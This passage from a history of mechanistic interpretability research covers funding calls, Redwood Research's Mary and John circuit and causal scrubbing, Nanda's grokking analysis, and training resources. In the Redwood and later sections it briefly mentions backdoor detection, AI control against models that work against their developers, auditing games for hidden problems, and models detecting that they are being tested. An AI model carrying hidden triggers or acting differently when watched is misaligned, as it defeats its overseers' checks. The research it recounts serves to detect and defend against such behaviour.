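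Applicants had to compare their methods with the strongest alternatives. *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy's guide to the research areas, cited an attempt to make a model less biased by adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder, where careful prompting had worked at least as well. In another study, researchers tried to estimate how often a model would produce a rare output, and a method that sampled inputs did better than one that modelled the activations.

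Probes had to meet a similar standard. If a researcher had plenty of labelled examples of bad behaviour, the probe was compared with a version of the model fine-tuned on those examples to detect it. If labels were scarce, the probe was compared with a model that had only been prompted to detect the behaviour. A probe that performed worse could still qualify if combining it with the other method improved the result. Several months before Anthropic used interpretability in its safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Open Philanthropy wrote that it knew of no case in which probes had proved useful for realistic oversight.

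For work on finding features, Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, by then the most widely studied method. Applicants had to state which of the method's limitations they meant to address. One example was that the method assumes features are sparse, while a model may also use properties present in almost every input, such as a word's position in the text.

In the 2021 call, Olah asked for rigorous understanding of small parts of a network and set no test of practical value. In its 2025 call, the same funder asked whether interpretability could do a job better than cheaper methods, though it still sought proposals on toy models and on fully reverse engineering more networks.

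Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, spent far more than $40 million. Its technical safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS notice for people who wanted to train as grantmakers. Both figures cover all technical AI safety, but even a small share for interpretability would have exceeded the individual university grants of 2022 to 2024.

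### Start-ups and their investors

Some companies began with charitable support. On the advice of an outside expert, Open Philanthropy gave Leap Labs $230,000 for interpretability methods that work on any kind of model, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*. Funders of research grants like this one do not expect a financial return.

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, raised venture capital in its first year to build tools for inspecting and adjusting AI models. It raised more in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic, which has its own interpretability team, invested in the 2025 round.

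Venture investors came to the field later than charities. Goodfire started the year after *Towards Monosemanticity* was published. By then, researchers could use sparse autoencoders to extract large numbers of features from a language model automatically, which was much easier to imagine as a product than months of work on ten curve detectors. Some investors evidently expected companies to pay for interpretability. Their investment is weaker evidence that the methods worked, since venture capitalists expect many of their investments to fail.

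### Was there outside money before 2021?

Public money was certainly available for interpretability in the broad sense. DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, aimed mainly at producing explanations to help people use and trust AI systems. Universities had also supported research on the internals of vision and language models for years.

Open Philanthropy's call for proposals in October 2021 appears to be the first substantial outside offer of funding for circuits work specifically, although smaller grants to individuals may have come earlier. Before then, Google and OpenAI employed the people who developed circuits research. The Distill prize rewarded clear explanations of any machine learning topic, and Anthropic's first investors, in May 2021, were funding an AI company as a whole.

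By then the Circuits thread had been finished for six months, and the first awards were another six months away. Grants therefore can't explain the field's founding results. They may not explain the start of the best-funded university programme either, because Bau and his colleagues released ROME in February 2022, two months before his first award under the call.

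## Redwood Research's interpretability programme, 2021 to 2023

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, far more money than any university group in the field. In 2021 it recommended four grants to the new organisation, worth $9.42 million in total. In August 2022 it added $10.7 million over 18 months, and it later gave another $5.3 million. The combined $25.4 million is about six times the value of the separate grants to Northeastern, Harvard, Stanford and Geiger's group. But the money was general support for everything Redwood did, including running an office that other AI safety organisations used, so the total doesn't show what the interpretability work cost.

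Redwood's first project was a classifier meant to reliably stop a language model from describing injuries. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, who helped to start Redwood, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined in December 2021, say that about six people began work on it in mid-2021. In late 2021 Redwood split its research between this project, which shrank to four people, and interpretability. Because Redwood was growing, interpretability probably took up more than half of its researchers' effort in 2022.

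Anthropic had shown Redwood its transformer research before publishing it, and Paul Christiano, who often advised Redwood, thought interpretability was a reasonable choice. Shlegeris also believed interpretability work suited his talent for inventing mathematical concepts, but he later called this a poor reason because that talent turned out to matter little.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

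Redwood's best-known result grew partly out of Shlegeris's suggestion that a colleague find "the biggest circuit ever". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and OpenAI had trained it on ordinary text rather than on this task.

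The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. To measure how strongly it preferred "Mary", they subtracted its score for "John" from its score for "Mary", using the scores before softmax turned them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

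A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model does something similar. They worked backwards from its answer using a new technique, path patching. In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads through all the later layers, so researchers can't tell whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Path patching isolates a single connection:

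1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The copy has no single right answer.
2. Choose a sending head and a receiver, which can be another head or the model's final output.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give the receiver what the sender produced for the copy. Keep the other heads between them as they were, so that the change can't take a detour.
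4. Recompute everything after the receiver and measure how far Mary's lead falls.

The researchers first used the final output as the receiver and found that patching three late-layer heads greatly reduced the lead. These heads attended most to "Mary", and the researchers suspected that the heads copied whatever name they attended to. To check, they passed 1,000 names through each head's output–value weights. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads "name mover heads".

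Next, the researchers looked for what made the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". They traced this to four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They repeated the search from there and found the heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it contributes |
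|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | The first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | The final "to" | The second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
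| Name mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | Raise Mary's score |
| Negative name mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lower Mary's score |
| Backup name mover heads | The final "to" | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Anthropic's papers had already described induction heads, but in this circuit they did a different job. An induction head that finds "went" after the first "John" would normally raise the score of "went". Here, later heads use its output mainly as a signal of where the first "John" is. The researchers tested this by replacing the output of the induction and duplicate token heads with output from other sentences. Changing the position signal reduced Mary's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing only the names reduced it by less than 8% as much.

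The two negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads might keep the model from being overconfident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### Three tests of the circuit

To see whether they had found the whole mechanism, the researchers ran the circuit by itself. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but preserved the grammar. They left the MLP blocks running.

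The first test was faithfulness, or whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. The circuit's lead was 3.10, which is 87% of the model's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. If a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough for the task, finding one of them gives a perfect score. The second test, completeness, therefore checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same heads. If F is the average lead, M the model, C the circuit and K a set of heads to remove, then

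|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. The 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The gap was small when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they built up K one step at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain why they mattered.

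The third test was for minimality, which means that every part of the circuit is needed. For each part, the researchers looked for a situation in which removing it made a difference, often after removing similar heads first. Every part passed, but the bar was low, since removing some parts changed the lead by only about 1% of its original size.

The researchers also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers. Its logit difference between the correct and incorrect names was within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than the full circuit's. But it failed the completeness test even for randomly chosen sets of heads, so checking faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

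The researchers also used their knowledge of the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names were repeated. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

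### What the explanation left out

The largest omission was the MLP blocks. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the later ones were removed together. The researchers also didn't know why the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "John". In a quick look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, they again found a few heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them attended to neither name.

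When the researchers removed all three name movers, Mary's lead fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Removing a part to see what it does can therefore make that part look much less important than it is. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't know whether it occurred in other tasks.

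*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later found such compensation across the full range of text that models train on, even when only one head was removed, though it was noisy and incomplete. Perhaps 30% of it came from a routine step that rescales the activations, so some of the apparent backup may not come from special heads.

Other published circuits have had similar trouble with minimality. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* formally tested several and found that two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they matched the model.

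The Mary and John circuit nevertheless became a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied when GPT-2 small gets the task wrong, partly because researchers could compare new findings with the known circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) included an answer in which GPT-5 described the main groups of heads but credited the work to Anthropic. The circuit is now so well known that it is a poor test of whether an AI system can discover circuits by itself.

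### Causal scrubbing

By late 2022 Redwood also had a stricter way to score explanations, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues described in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. They noted that researchers had done little work on measuring how well an interpretation explains a model's behaviour. Causal scrubbing treats an explanation as a claim about which activations are interchangeable.

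Suppose a researcher claims that the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name. The heads' output for the Mary and John sentence should then be interchangeable with their output for "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to", where the repeated name is in the same place. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by making such swaps throughout the model. The researcher replaces each part's activation with one from a random input that matches the original in whatever information the part is supposed to carry. For parts that are supposed to be irrelevant, any input will do. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. Here it would do worse, because the S-inhibition heads also carry some information about the name itself.

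Redwood usually reported the result as the share of the loss, or prediction error, that a hypothesis explains:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model).

L_model is the intact model's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when its answers come from unrelated inputs. In an invented example where L_model is 2, L_scrubbed is 4.6 and L_random is 6, the hypothesis explains (6 − 4.6) / (6 − 2), or 35%.

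*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a simple account of induction heads, close to the one Olsson and colleagues had given, on a two-layer model without MLP blocks, where induction heads should be easiest to explain. The simple account scored low. A somewhat more general hypothesis scored 89%, but even this was not fully specific or easy for a person to understand. The low score means that much of the heads' benefit to this model depended on information that the simple account left out, not that induction heads don't exist or don't copy tokens.

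Variengien then applied causal scrubbing to the circuit he had helped discover. The scrubbed model kept 50% of Mary's lead when he let the MLP blocks act on every path in the circuit, and 22% when he specified more exactly which paths mattered. Results varied widely between sentences, but he used 100 of them, so the averages are still informative.

The scores are lower than the 87% for faithfulness partly because causal scrubbing is a harsher test. It swaps in activations from other sentences, which disrupts the model more than using averages does, and it tests individual paths as well as heads. Variengien concluded that his team's explanation was worse than he had thought, though not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. He still considered the circuit one of the best short descriptions of how the model did the task, but thought many more paths mattered.

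A high percentage of recovered loss can also be misleading. Redwood had scrubbed a tiny model that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, yet the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.57 it would have had by giving the same probability every time. The original model was so confident that its mistakes after scrubbing greatly increased the loss.

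### Why Redwood stopped

The low scores surprised Redwood. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that several explanations they had considered good got unimpressive scores when tested. They also felt the research literature had led them to expect a deeper understanding than it contained, although Greenblatt acknowledged that they might not have read it carefully enough.

Greenblatt's own research, most of it unpublished, led to a similar conclusion. He studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this question because the choice accounts for a relatively large part of a model's prediction error, rather than because it looked easy to explain. He broke the predictions down into contributions from individual words and increasingly complicated corrections, and found a mass of small heuristics, some of which depended on details such as capital letters. He knew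 of no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

This result is relevant to the Mary and John circuit, because Wang and colleagues had chosen their task partly for its simple solution. Greenblatt thought that researchers tended to pick behaviours they could explain and then overlook how much of the behaviour the explanation covered. His results are unpublished, so outsiders can't check them. He also warned that findings from small models might not fully apply to large ones.

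REMIX, Redwood's residency in mechanistic interpretability, took a week's break in December 2022. During the break, Shlegeris spent time alone in the classroom wondering whether the approach made sense, and he became much more pessimistic about it. Redwood had also been listing problems that people could solve only by looking inside a model. For most of them, the first thing to try did not involve an explanation that humans could understand.

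In early 2023 Redwood looked for tasks where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage. In one project, the team tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They began with complicated methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, but eventually found that simple ones worked better.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt also blamed themselves for looking for a single method that would explain everything and for spending too long on software. Shlegeris thought they should have acted more like biologists with the first microscope, running many quick experiments and reporting anything interesting. He also said that Redwood should basically not have done interpretability at all. They gave this account around mid-2025, after Redwood had succeeded in another field, and that success may have made the earlier work look worse. It is hard to tell how much of the disappointment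 came from the field's difficulty and how much from Redwood's inexperience.

That other field was AI control, which Redwood took up later in 2023. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers and design checks to stop or catch it, rather than trying to read its intentions. Redwood now lists control among its main areas of work.

### Researchers who carried on

In December 2023 Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues published a debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt argued that current methods explained too little of a model's performance to be close to useful. But he thought it was hard to be confident that a new field would fail, and he was somewhat encouraged by recent results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Redwood had turned away from interpretability before Anthropic published *Towards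 Monosemanticity* that October.

People who continued working on interpretability often needed less from it than Greenblatt was asking. Christiano had argued in 2021 that even partial understanding could give a clear warning of danger. Anthropic researchers later ran auditing games, in which teams search a model for a hidden problem. Greenblatt observed that noticing a few active features had been enough in these games, without a detailed explanation, and he suspected that much simpler tools would have worked too.

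Greenblatt and Shlegeris also thought that Anthropic's staff were generally more optimistic about interpretability than they were. Greenblatt feared that the company was counting on it to solve most safety problems, which he considered very unlikely at the field's rate of progress. Both men were outsiders to Anthropic, and Redwood had once competed with it for staff.

Nanda, who had once hoped to reverse engineer models completely, continued but lowered his ambitions. In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said his view of the field had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", with interpretability as one useful safety tool among many.

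That December, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described his Google DeepMind team's turn towards work that it could test on practical tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model detected that it was being tested, where the simple method of adjusting activations had worked better than more complex ones. Redwood had reached a similar conclusion about simple methods almost three years earlier. Nanda's team still saw a use for interpretability researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that their skills and tools transferred well to neglected problems outside the traditional field, and it invited others to join the team in this work.

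## Training programmes, free tools and open-problem lists

In 2022, students who wanted to learn mechanistic interpretability had few potential university supervisors. Most people who had done circuits research worked at companies such as Anthropic or at Redwood. Newcomers instead relied on mentoring programmes, courses, free software and lists of unsolved problems. Neel Nanda produced an unusually large share of this material and also became one of the field's busiest mentors.

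### Learning outside a university

MATS, which began in 2021 and whose funders include Open Philanthropy, comes closest to replacing a supervisor. Applicants can ask to work with a particular mentor, much as doctoral applicants approach a professor. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that MATS was his main way of mentoring people. He had sent the same reply about MATS to so many strangers who emailed him for help that he thought he should put it on his website.

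Redwood's REMIX residency taught a group of newcomers in the winter of 2022 to 2023. It was badly timed, because Redwood was about to give up the approach they learned.

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a programming course whose materials people can also use without joining the programme. In early 2024 a group at the Recurse Center, a New York retreat for programmers, finished most of the course with one member guiding them. Two of them then took an optional track and reproduced Nanda's best-known result. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, described this as harder than the rest of the course. Nanda recommends that people taking such courses write the code themselves and use a language model only as a tutor, because otherwise they won't understand what they have built.

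Any number of people can take a course like ARENA, but they can't learn from it whether a research idea is good. Nanda considered judging ideas the harder skill to learn. He told beginners that they needed less preparation than they feared to start research, but that doing it well was difficult, especially without a mentor. He added that a PhD takes several years to teach this. He also suggested writing to junior researchers instead of team leaders, since someone who joined a team six months ago can often give useful advice and has more time.

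### From Anthropic to Google DeepMind

Nanda doesn't have a PhD. He graduated from Cambridge, did several research internships and joined Anthropic, where he worked with Olah on the first transformer papers. He left in 2022. In *Interlude*, a post on his website, he described the following months as time off and "poking around at some independent research". When the AI safety podcast AXRP interviewed him for an episode released in early 2023, he was producing teaching resources and was about to join DeepMind.

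Nanda expected to be an ordinary member of the interpretability team there, but its leader stepped down a few months later and he gradually took over. When he described this to 80,000 Hours at age 26, he attributed his career mostly to luck. He had entered the field when it was tiny and growing fast, and people who do that can become some of its most experienced researchers within a few years without being exceptionally good.

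This was partly luck and partly the project he did between the two jobs. He says people often know him for that project.

### How a small network adds

The project was about grokking, a phenomenon that OpenAI researchers had discovered. Small networks that learn arithmetic sometimes memorise their training examples, fail on all others for a long time, and then abruptly start to get the others right. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published a first explanation that August in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a forum post with a notebook of code. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) turned it into a conference paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

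Researchers trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 30 is 130, which is 17 past a full turn, so the answer is 17. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

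Nanda found that the trained network places numbers on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it puts the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn takes care of the "modulo 113". The network works in four steps:

1. Its first weights turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, as in school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
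3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, the weights can store them.
4. The network does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results to get a score for each c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. In step 3 this happens only when c is the right answer.

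One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. In the 100 + 30 example, at k = 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1 and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because 14 times the error of 8 is 112, one short of a full turn. At the other four frequencies, 25 scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals only about 1.4.

### Checking the algorithm

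The strongest evidence came from replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the formulas, the network's error rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. They then deleted everything from the output except the five frequencies, and the error fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made the network much worse.

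Paul Christiano's test of understanding was to replace part of a network without making the network worse. The modular-addition network passes this test far more convincingly than the curve circuit did, but it is also a much easier case because it does only one task and mathematicians already knew the trigonometry it uses.

The researchers claim in the paper's abstract to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but 79 neurons did not meet their standard for a good fit. Nanda later acknowledged that some details of the model remained unclear.

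Knowing the algorithm let the researchers look for it during training, before it showed in the network's answers. They used two measures. One keeps only the five frequencies in the output and tests how well the network does with them alone. The other removes the five and tests the network on its training examples, which shows how much it still relies on memory. These measures divided the training into three phases:

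- **Memorisation,** up to about pass 1,400. The network learns the training examples and makes no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation,** from about 1,400 to 9,400. The network gradually shifts to the trigonometric method, although its performance on unseen pairs hardly changes.
- **Cleanup,** from about 9,400 to 14,000. The network sheds what it memorised, and its error on unseen pairs suddenly drops.

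Weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, drives this. It favours the trigonometric method, which needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks did not grok.

The sudden improvement was therefore the late result of a gradual change. This was relevant to people who worry that large models could acquire dangerous abilities without warning, because measuring the right circuit might give them notice. But the researchers could define their measures only after reverse engineering the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

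### How much of it was one person's work?

The project needed very little computing power. According to *Grokking on modular addition*, an outside reproduction, the training run takes about 21 minutes on one mid-range graphics chip, or roughly three hours on an ordinary processor.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Nanda did the reverse engineering and worked out the two measures and the three phases. Tom Lieberum built the simplified version of the task and first noticed that the model's internals were periodic. Lawrence Chan checked how far the results held in other small models and gave "invaluable" help with the paper's framing and writing. Jess Smith ran further experiments, and Jacob Steinhardt suggested organising the paper around measures of progress.

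Nanda also thanked Anthropic's interpretability team, above all Olah, for mentoring without which the investigation "would never have happened". The project shows that an outsider could do notable work with cheap equipment, though Nanda had just left that team, one of the best places to learn the subject.

Nanda later reviewed *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* and judged that its main value was in proving that researchers could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He had also, partly by accident, picked a puzzle that interested people outside interpretability. The International Conference on Learning Representations accepted the paper in 2023 for an oral presentation and labelled it a top-25% paper. Nanda thought this made the work seem more legitimate, but that going viral on Twitter brought it much more attention. He also thought people often overrated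 the result and were too interested in the algorithm itself.

### TransformerLens and the guides

Nanda's August 2022 post ended with ideas for follow-up projects and an offer to hire an assistant. Over the next few months he produced a glossary, a step-by-step guide for beginners, a quick-start guide for hackathons and YouTube videos explaining papers, which together came close to a self-study course.

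Nanda also created TransformerLens, a free software library. With a few lines of code, a user can load a model such as GPT-2, read its activations at any layer and change them to see what happens. Anthropic's researchers had an internal tool for this work, Garcon, but without TransformerLens outsiders had to write much of the code themselves. In *200 COP in MI*, part of his list of open problems, Nanda argued that good tools mattered especially in a field too young to have an established toolkit. The number of circuits a network might contain is enormous, and researchers also have to check that a circuit they think they have found is really there.

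TransformerLens made small experiments quick, which suited beginners, whereas the later NNsight library was aimed at much larger models.

Nanda built Neuroscope for people who didn't want to program much. The website shows the passages of text that most strongly activate each neuron in several language models. OpenAI's Microscope was an earlier, similar tool for vision models.

### Two hundred problems, graded by difficulty

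Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that began in December 2022, gave beginners small projects to work on. He sorted the problems into nine areas, including toy language models, circuits in real language models, superposition, image models and reinforcement learning. Each post explained why the area mattered and which mistakes to avoid. Nanda marked the problems he found most exciting and graded every problem by difficulty from A to D, with ranges such as B–C where a problem had an easy and a hard version. He called the grades rough and subjective.

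| Grade | Nanda's description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation | Work out how a transformer sorts a short list of numbers |
| B | Open to beginners, but at least several weeks | Work out how a transformer adds five-digit numbers |
| C | Harder or vaguer, perhaps an internship of two to three months | Reverse engineer a model trained on the board game Othello |
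| D | Ambitious, with only a rough idea of how to proceed | Explore whether large networks contain small ones that could have learned the task alone |

In his *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, Nanda told hackathon participants that they should be able to make progress on any problem rated A and perhaps on one rated B.

Several problems addressed questions other researchers had left open. Eleven of them extended Redwood's work on how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. For instance, Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the model's backup heads. Nanda pointed out that GPT-Neo, a similar model, was trained without dropout, so researchers could test this by checking whether it also had backup heads.

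### From the list to published papers

Volunteers kept the public *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which has one column for finished work and another where people can sign up for a problem. Several of its entries lead to papers, including ones on graph problems and on models trained to do several kinds of arithmetic. Three other examples provide varying degrees of evidence that the list had an influence.

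Five-digit addition is the clearest case. Nanda had asked how a one-layer transformer does it, and whether its method resembles the trigonometric one. For this problem, the spreadsheet links to an explanation that Philip Quirke posted in October 2023. *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, from the same month, appears to be the full paper. According to the paper, the model adds digit by digit with carries, much as children learn to do, and computes each digit one step before writing it. When the researchers disabled the attention heads at one step, the model made errors mainly in one digit of the answer. This account fits Nanda's earlier observation that such models learn each digit in a separate jump.

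Another B problem was to work out how models continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday". For this problem, the spreadsheet links to a forum post on GPT-2 small and a December 2023 paper that continued the work. It also lists a rough hackathon project.

The link for factual recall, a C problem, is weaker evidence. Nanda had suggested starting from the ROME paper. The spreadsheet links to a paper from April 2023, only four months after the list. Researchers had studied how models recall facts well before the list existed, so the paper's authors may have begun their project without it. An entry shows only that someone's work matched a problem, not that the list prompted the work.

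The entries that don't lead to papers show more clearly who used the list. They include code repositories, hackathon projects, what looks like a final project for a Yale course, and a student's plan for a bachelor's thesis. People who solved the problem of finding the largest number in a list also began to prove their explanation with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

For many problems, nobody reported any work. A copy of the spreadsheet that includes sign-ups as late as May 2025 shows no finished work on any of the 23 problems about toy language models, although Nanda had written a whole post recommending that area.

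### A list by one person and a list by a field

By July 2024 Nanda no longer recommended his list as a reliable source of problems. He noted that it didn't mention sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the most active areas of research in the field and on his own team. When Apollo Research, a London AI safety organisation, published its own project ideas, it called Nanda's list very useful to people entering the field but said many of its ideas no longer reflected the frontier.

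*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in 2025 in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It has authors from more than ten organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard, and one author gave MATS as his affiliation. Nanda, by contrast, had written his list himself, with feedback from friends and colleagues, and posted it on forums.

The two are also for different readers. Nanda wanted a newcomer to choose a problem and start that week, so his typical entry is a sentence or two about a particular model. The 2025 paper describes what the whole field should work on, including weaknesses in the methods, how to apply the methods to particular goals, and the social and technical questions that interpretability raises. A professional researcher can use it to plan several years of work, but a student with two free weeks would get more from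 the earlier list, even though it is outdated.

The 2025 paper had a broader group of authors than Nanda's 2022 list, but the group included Nanda and three people who had commented on that list, Lee Sharkey, Stephen Casper and Arthur Conmy. Conmy had also co-written Redwood's paper on the Mary and John circuit, and by 2025 he was at Google DeepMind.

### What became of the people

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, he said Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years. Wiblin thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies and several more held important government or regulatory roles.

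Seven out of 50 (14%) would be a good result for a field this small. But Wiblin gave these numbers while introducing a guest, and he did not say who counted as mentored or what made the work important. The numbers also leave out most of the 50, some of whom may be doing equally good research at universities or nonprofits.

Outcome figures for training programmes have similar problems, since they mostly come from the programmes or their mentors and rarely include a comparison group. Nanda gets more requests than he can answer and chooses people who show signs of competence. They would probably have done better than average even without his help. A fairer test would compare the weakest applicants a mentor accepted with the strongest ones he rejected, and follow both groups for several years.

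### Too many newcomers on too few topics?

A newcomer in 2023 could learn the vocabulary from Nanda's glossary, pick a problem from his list, study it with his library and then apply to work with him at MATS. This was efficient, but one person's judgement shaped what many beginners thought the field was. Nanda apologised in his beginners' guide for linking mostly to his own resources, and he urged readers of his problem list to seek other researchers' opinions.

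The topics that attracted newcomers were also narrow. ARENA students reproduced the modular-addition result, and researchers kept studying it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the method to other mathematical operations to test whether different networks learn the same algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found that networks without attention use every available frequency (56 when the modulus is 113), while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings could also produce a different circuit.

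Research on this topic continued into 2026, when *The Discrete-Log Clock* explained how a transformer multiplies modulo a prime. Earlier studies had found multiplication much messier than addition, but the paper argues that they analysed the network in the wrong mathematical terms. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When analysed in terms of exponents, the network's representation is as tidy as the one for addition.

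Such results can be good science but a poor use of researchers' time in a growing field. Toy problems are excellent for learning because they have known right answers, but each further improvement in understanding one adds less to knowledge of large language models. Greenblatt had made a related complaint about researchers who choose behaviours they can already explain.

The spreadsheet is some evidence against the worry, because it shows that people didn't work through Nanda's list as instructed. They ignored most of his toy language models, and when sparse autoencoders appeared, much of the field moved to that method, which wasn't on the list. Mentors are also scarce. Without Nanda's stream at MATS, a participant might have worked on a more original topic, but might equally have had no supervision and given up.

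Nanda was unsure how many of these people the field should have. In his review of the grokking post, he wrote that some of the effort going into mechanistic interpretability could plausibly do more good in other kinds of alignment research. He still favoured bringing in newcomers, because people suit different kinds of work and many came for the science, with no prior interest in alignment.

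## University groups and academic workshops

Many academics were studying the internals of language models before circuits researchers began to. Most worked in NLP and published at computational linguistics conferences, which circuits researchers rarely attended.

### Language researchers before circuits

Older language software contained explicit grammar, such as rules about nouns and verbs. When neural networks replaced it, researchers wanted to know whether the networks had learned anything similar. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces such studies to before the deep learning revival.

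The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in Brussels in November 2018, as part of EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. It received 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, according to its organisers' report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019). Some of the work resembled circuits research. One group generated sequences of words that strongly activated a chosen neuron, the textual counterpart of feature visualization. Two others examined attention heads in transformers, three years before Anthropic's first paper on the subject.

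Mario Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for studying how a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. They trained probes to read this from the model's internal state. When a probe was wrong, they shifted the state in the direction that would correct the probe, and the model's own predictions improved. The probe had therefore found information that the model used.

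Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, however, found that probes could identify parts of speech quite accurately even in an untrained network with random weights. The network still preserved the identity of nearby words, so the probe could learn the grammar by itself.

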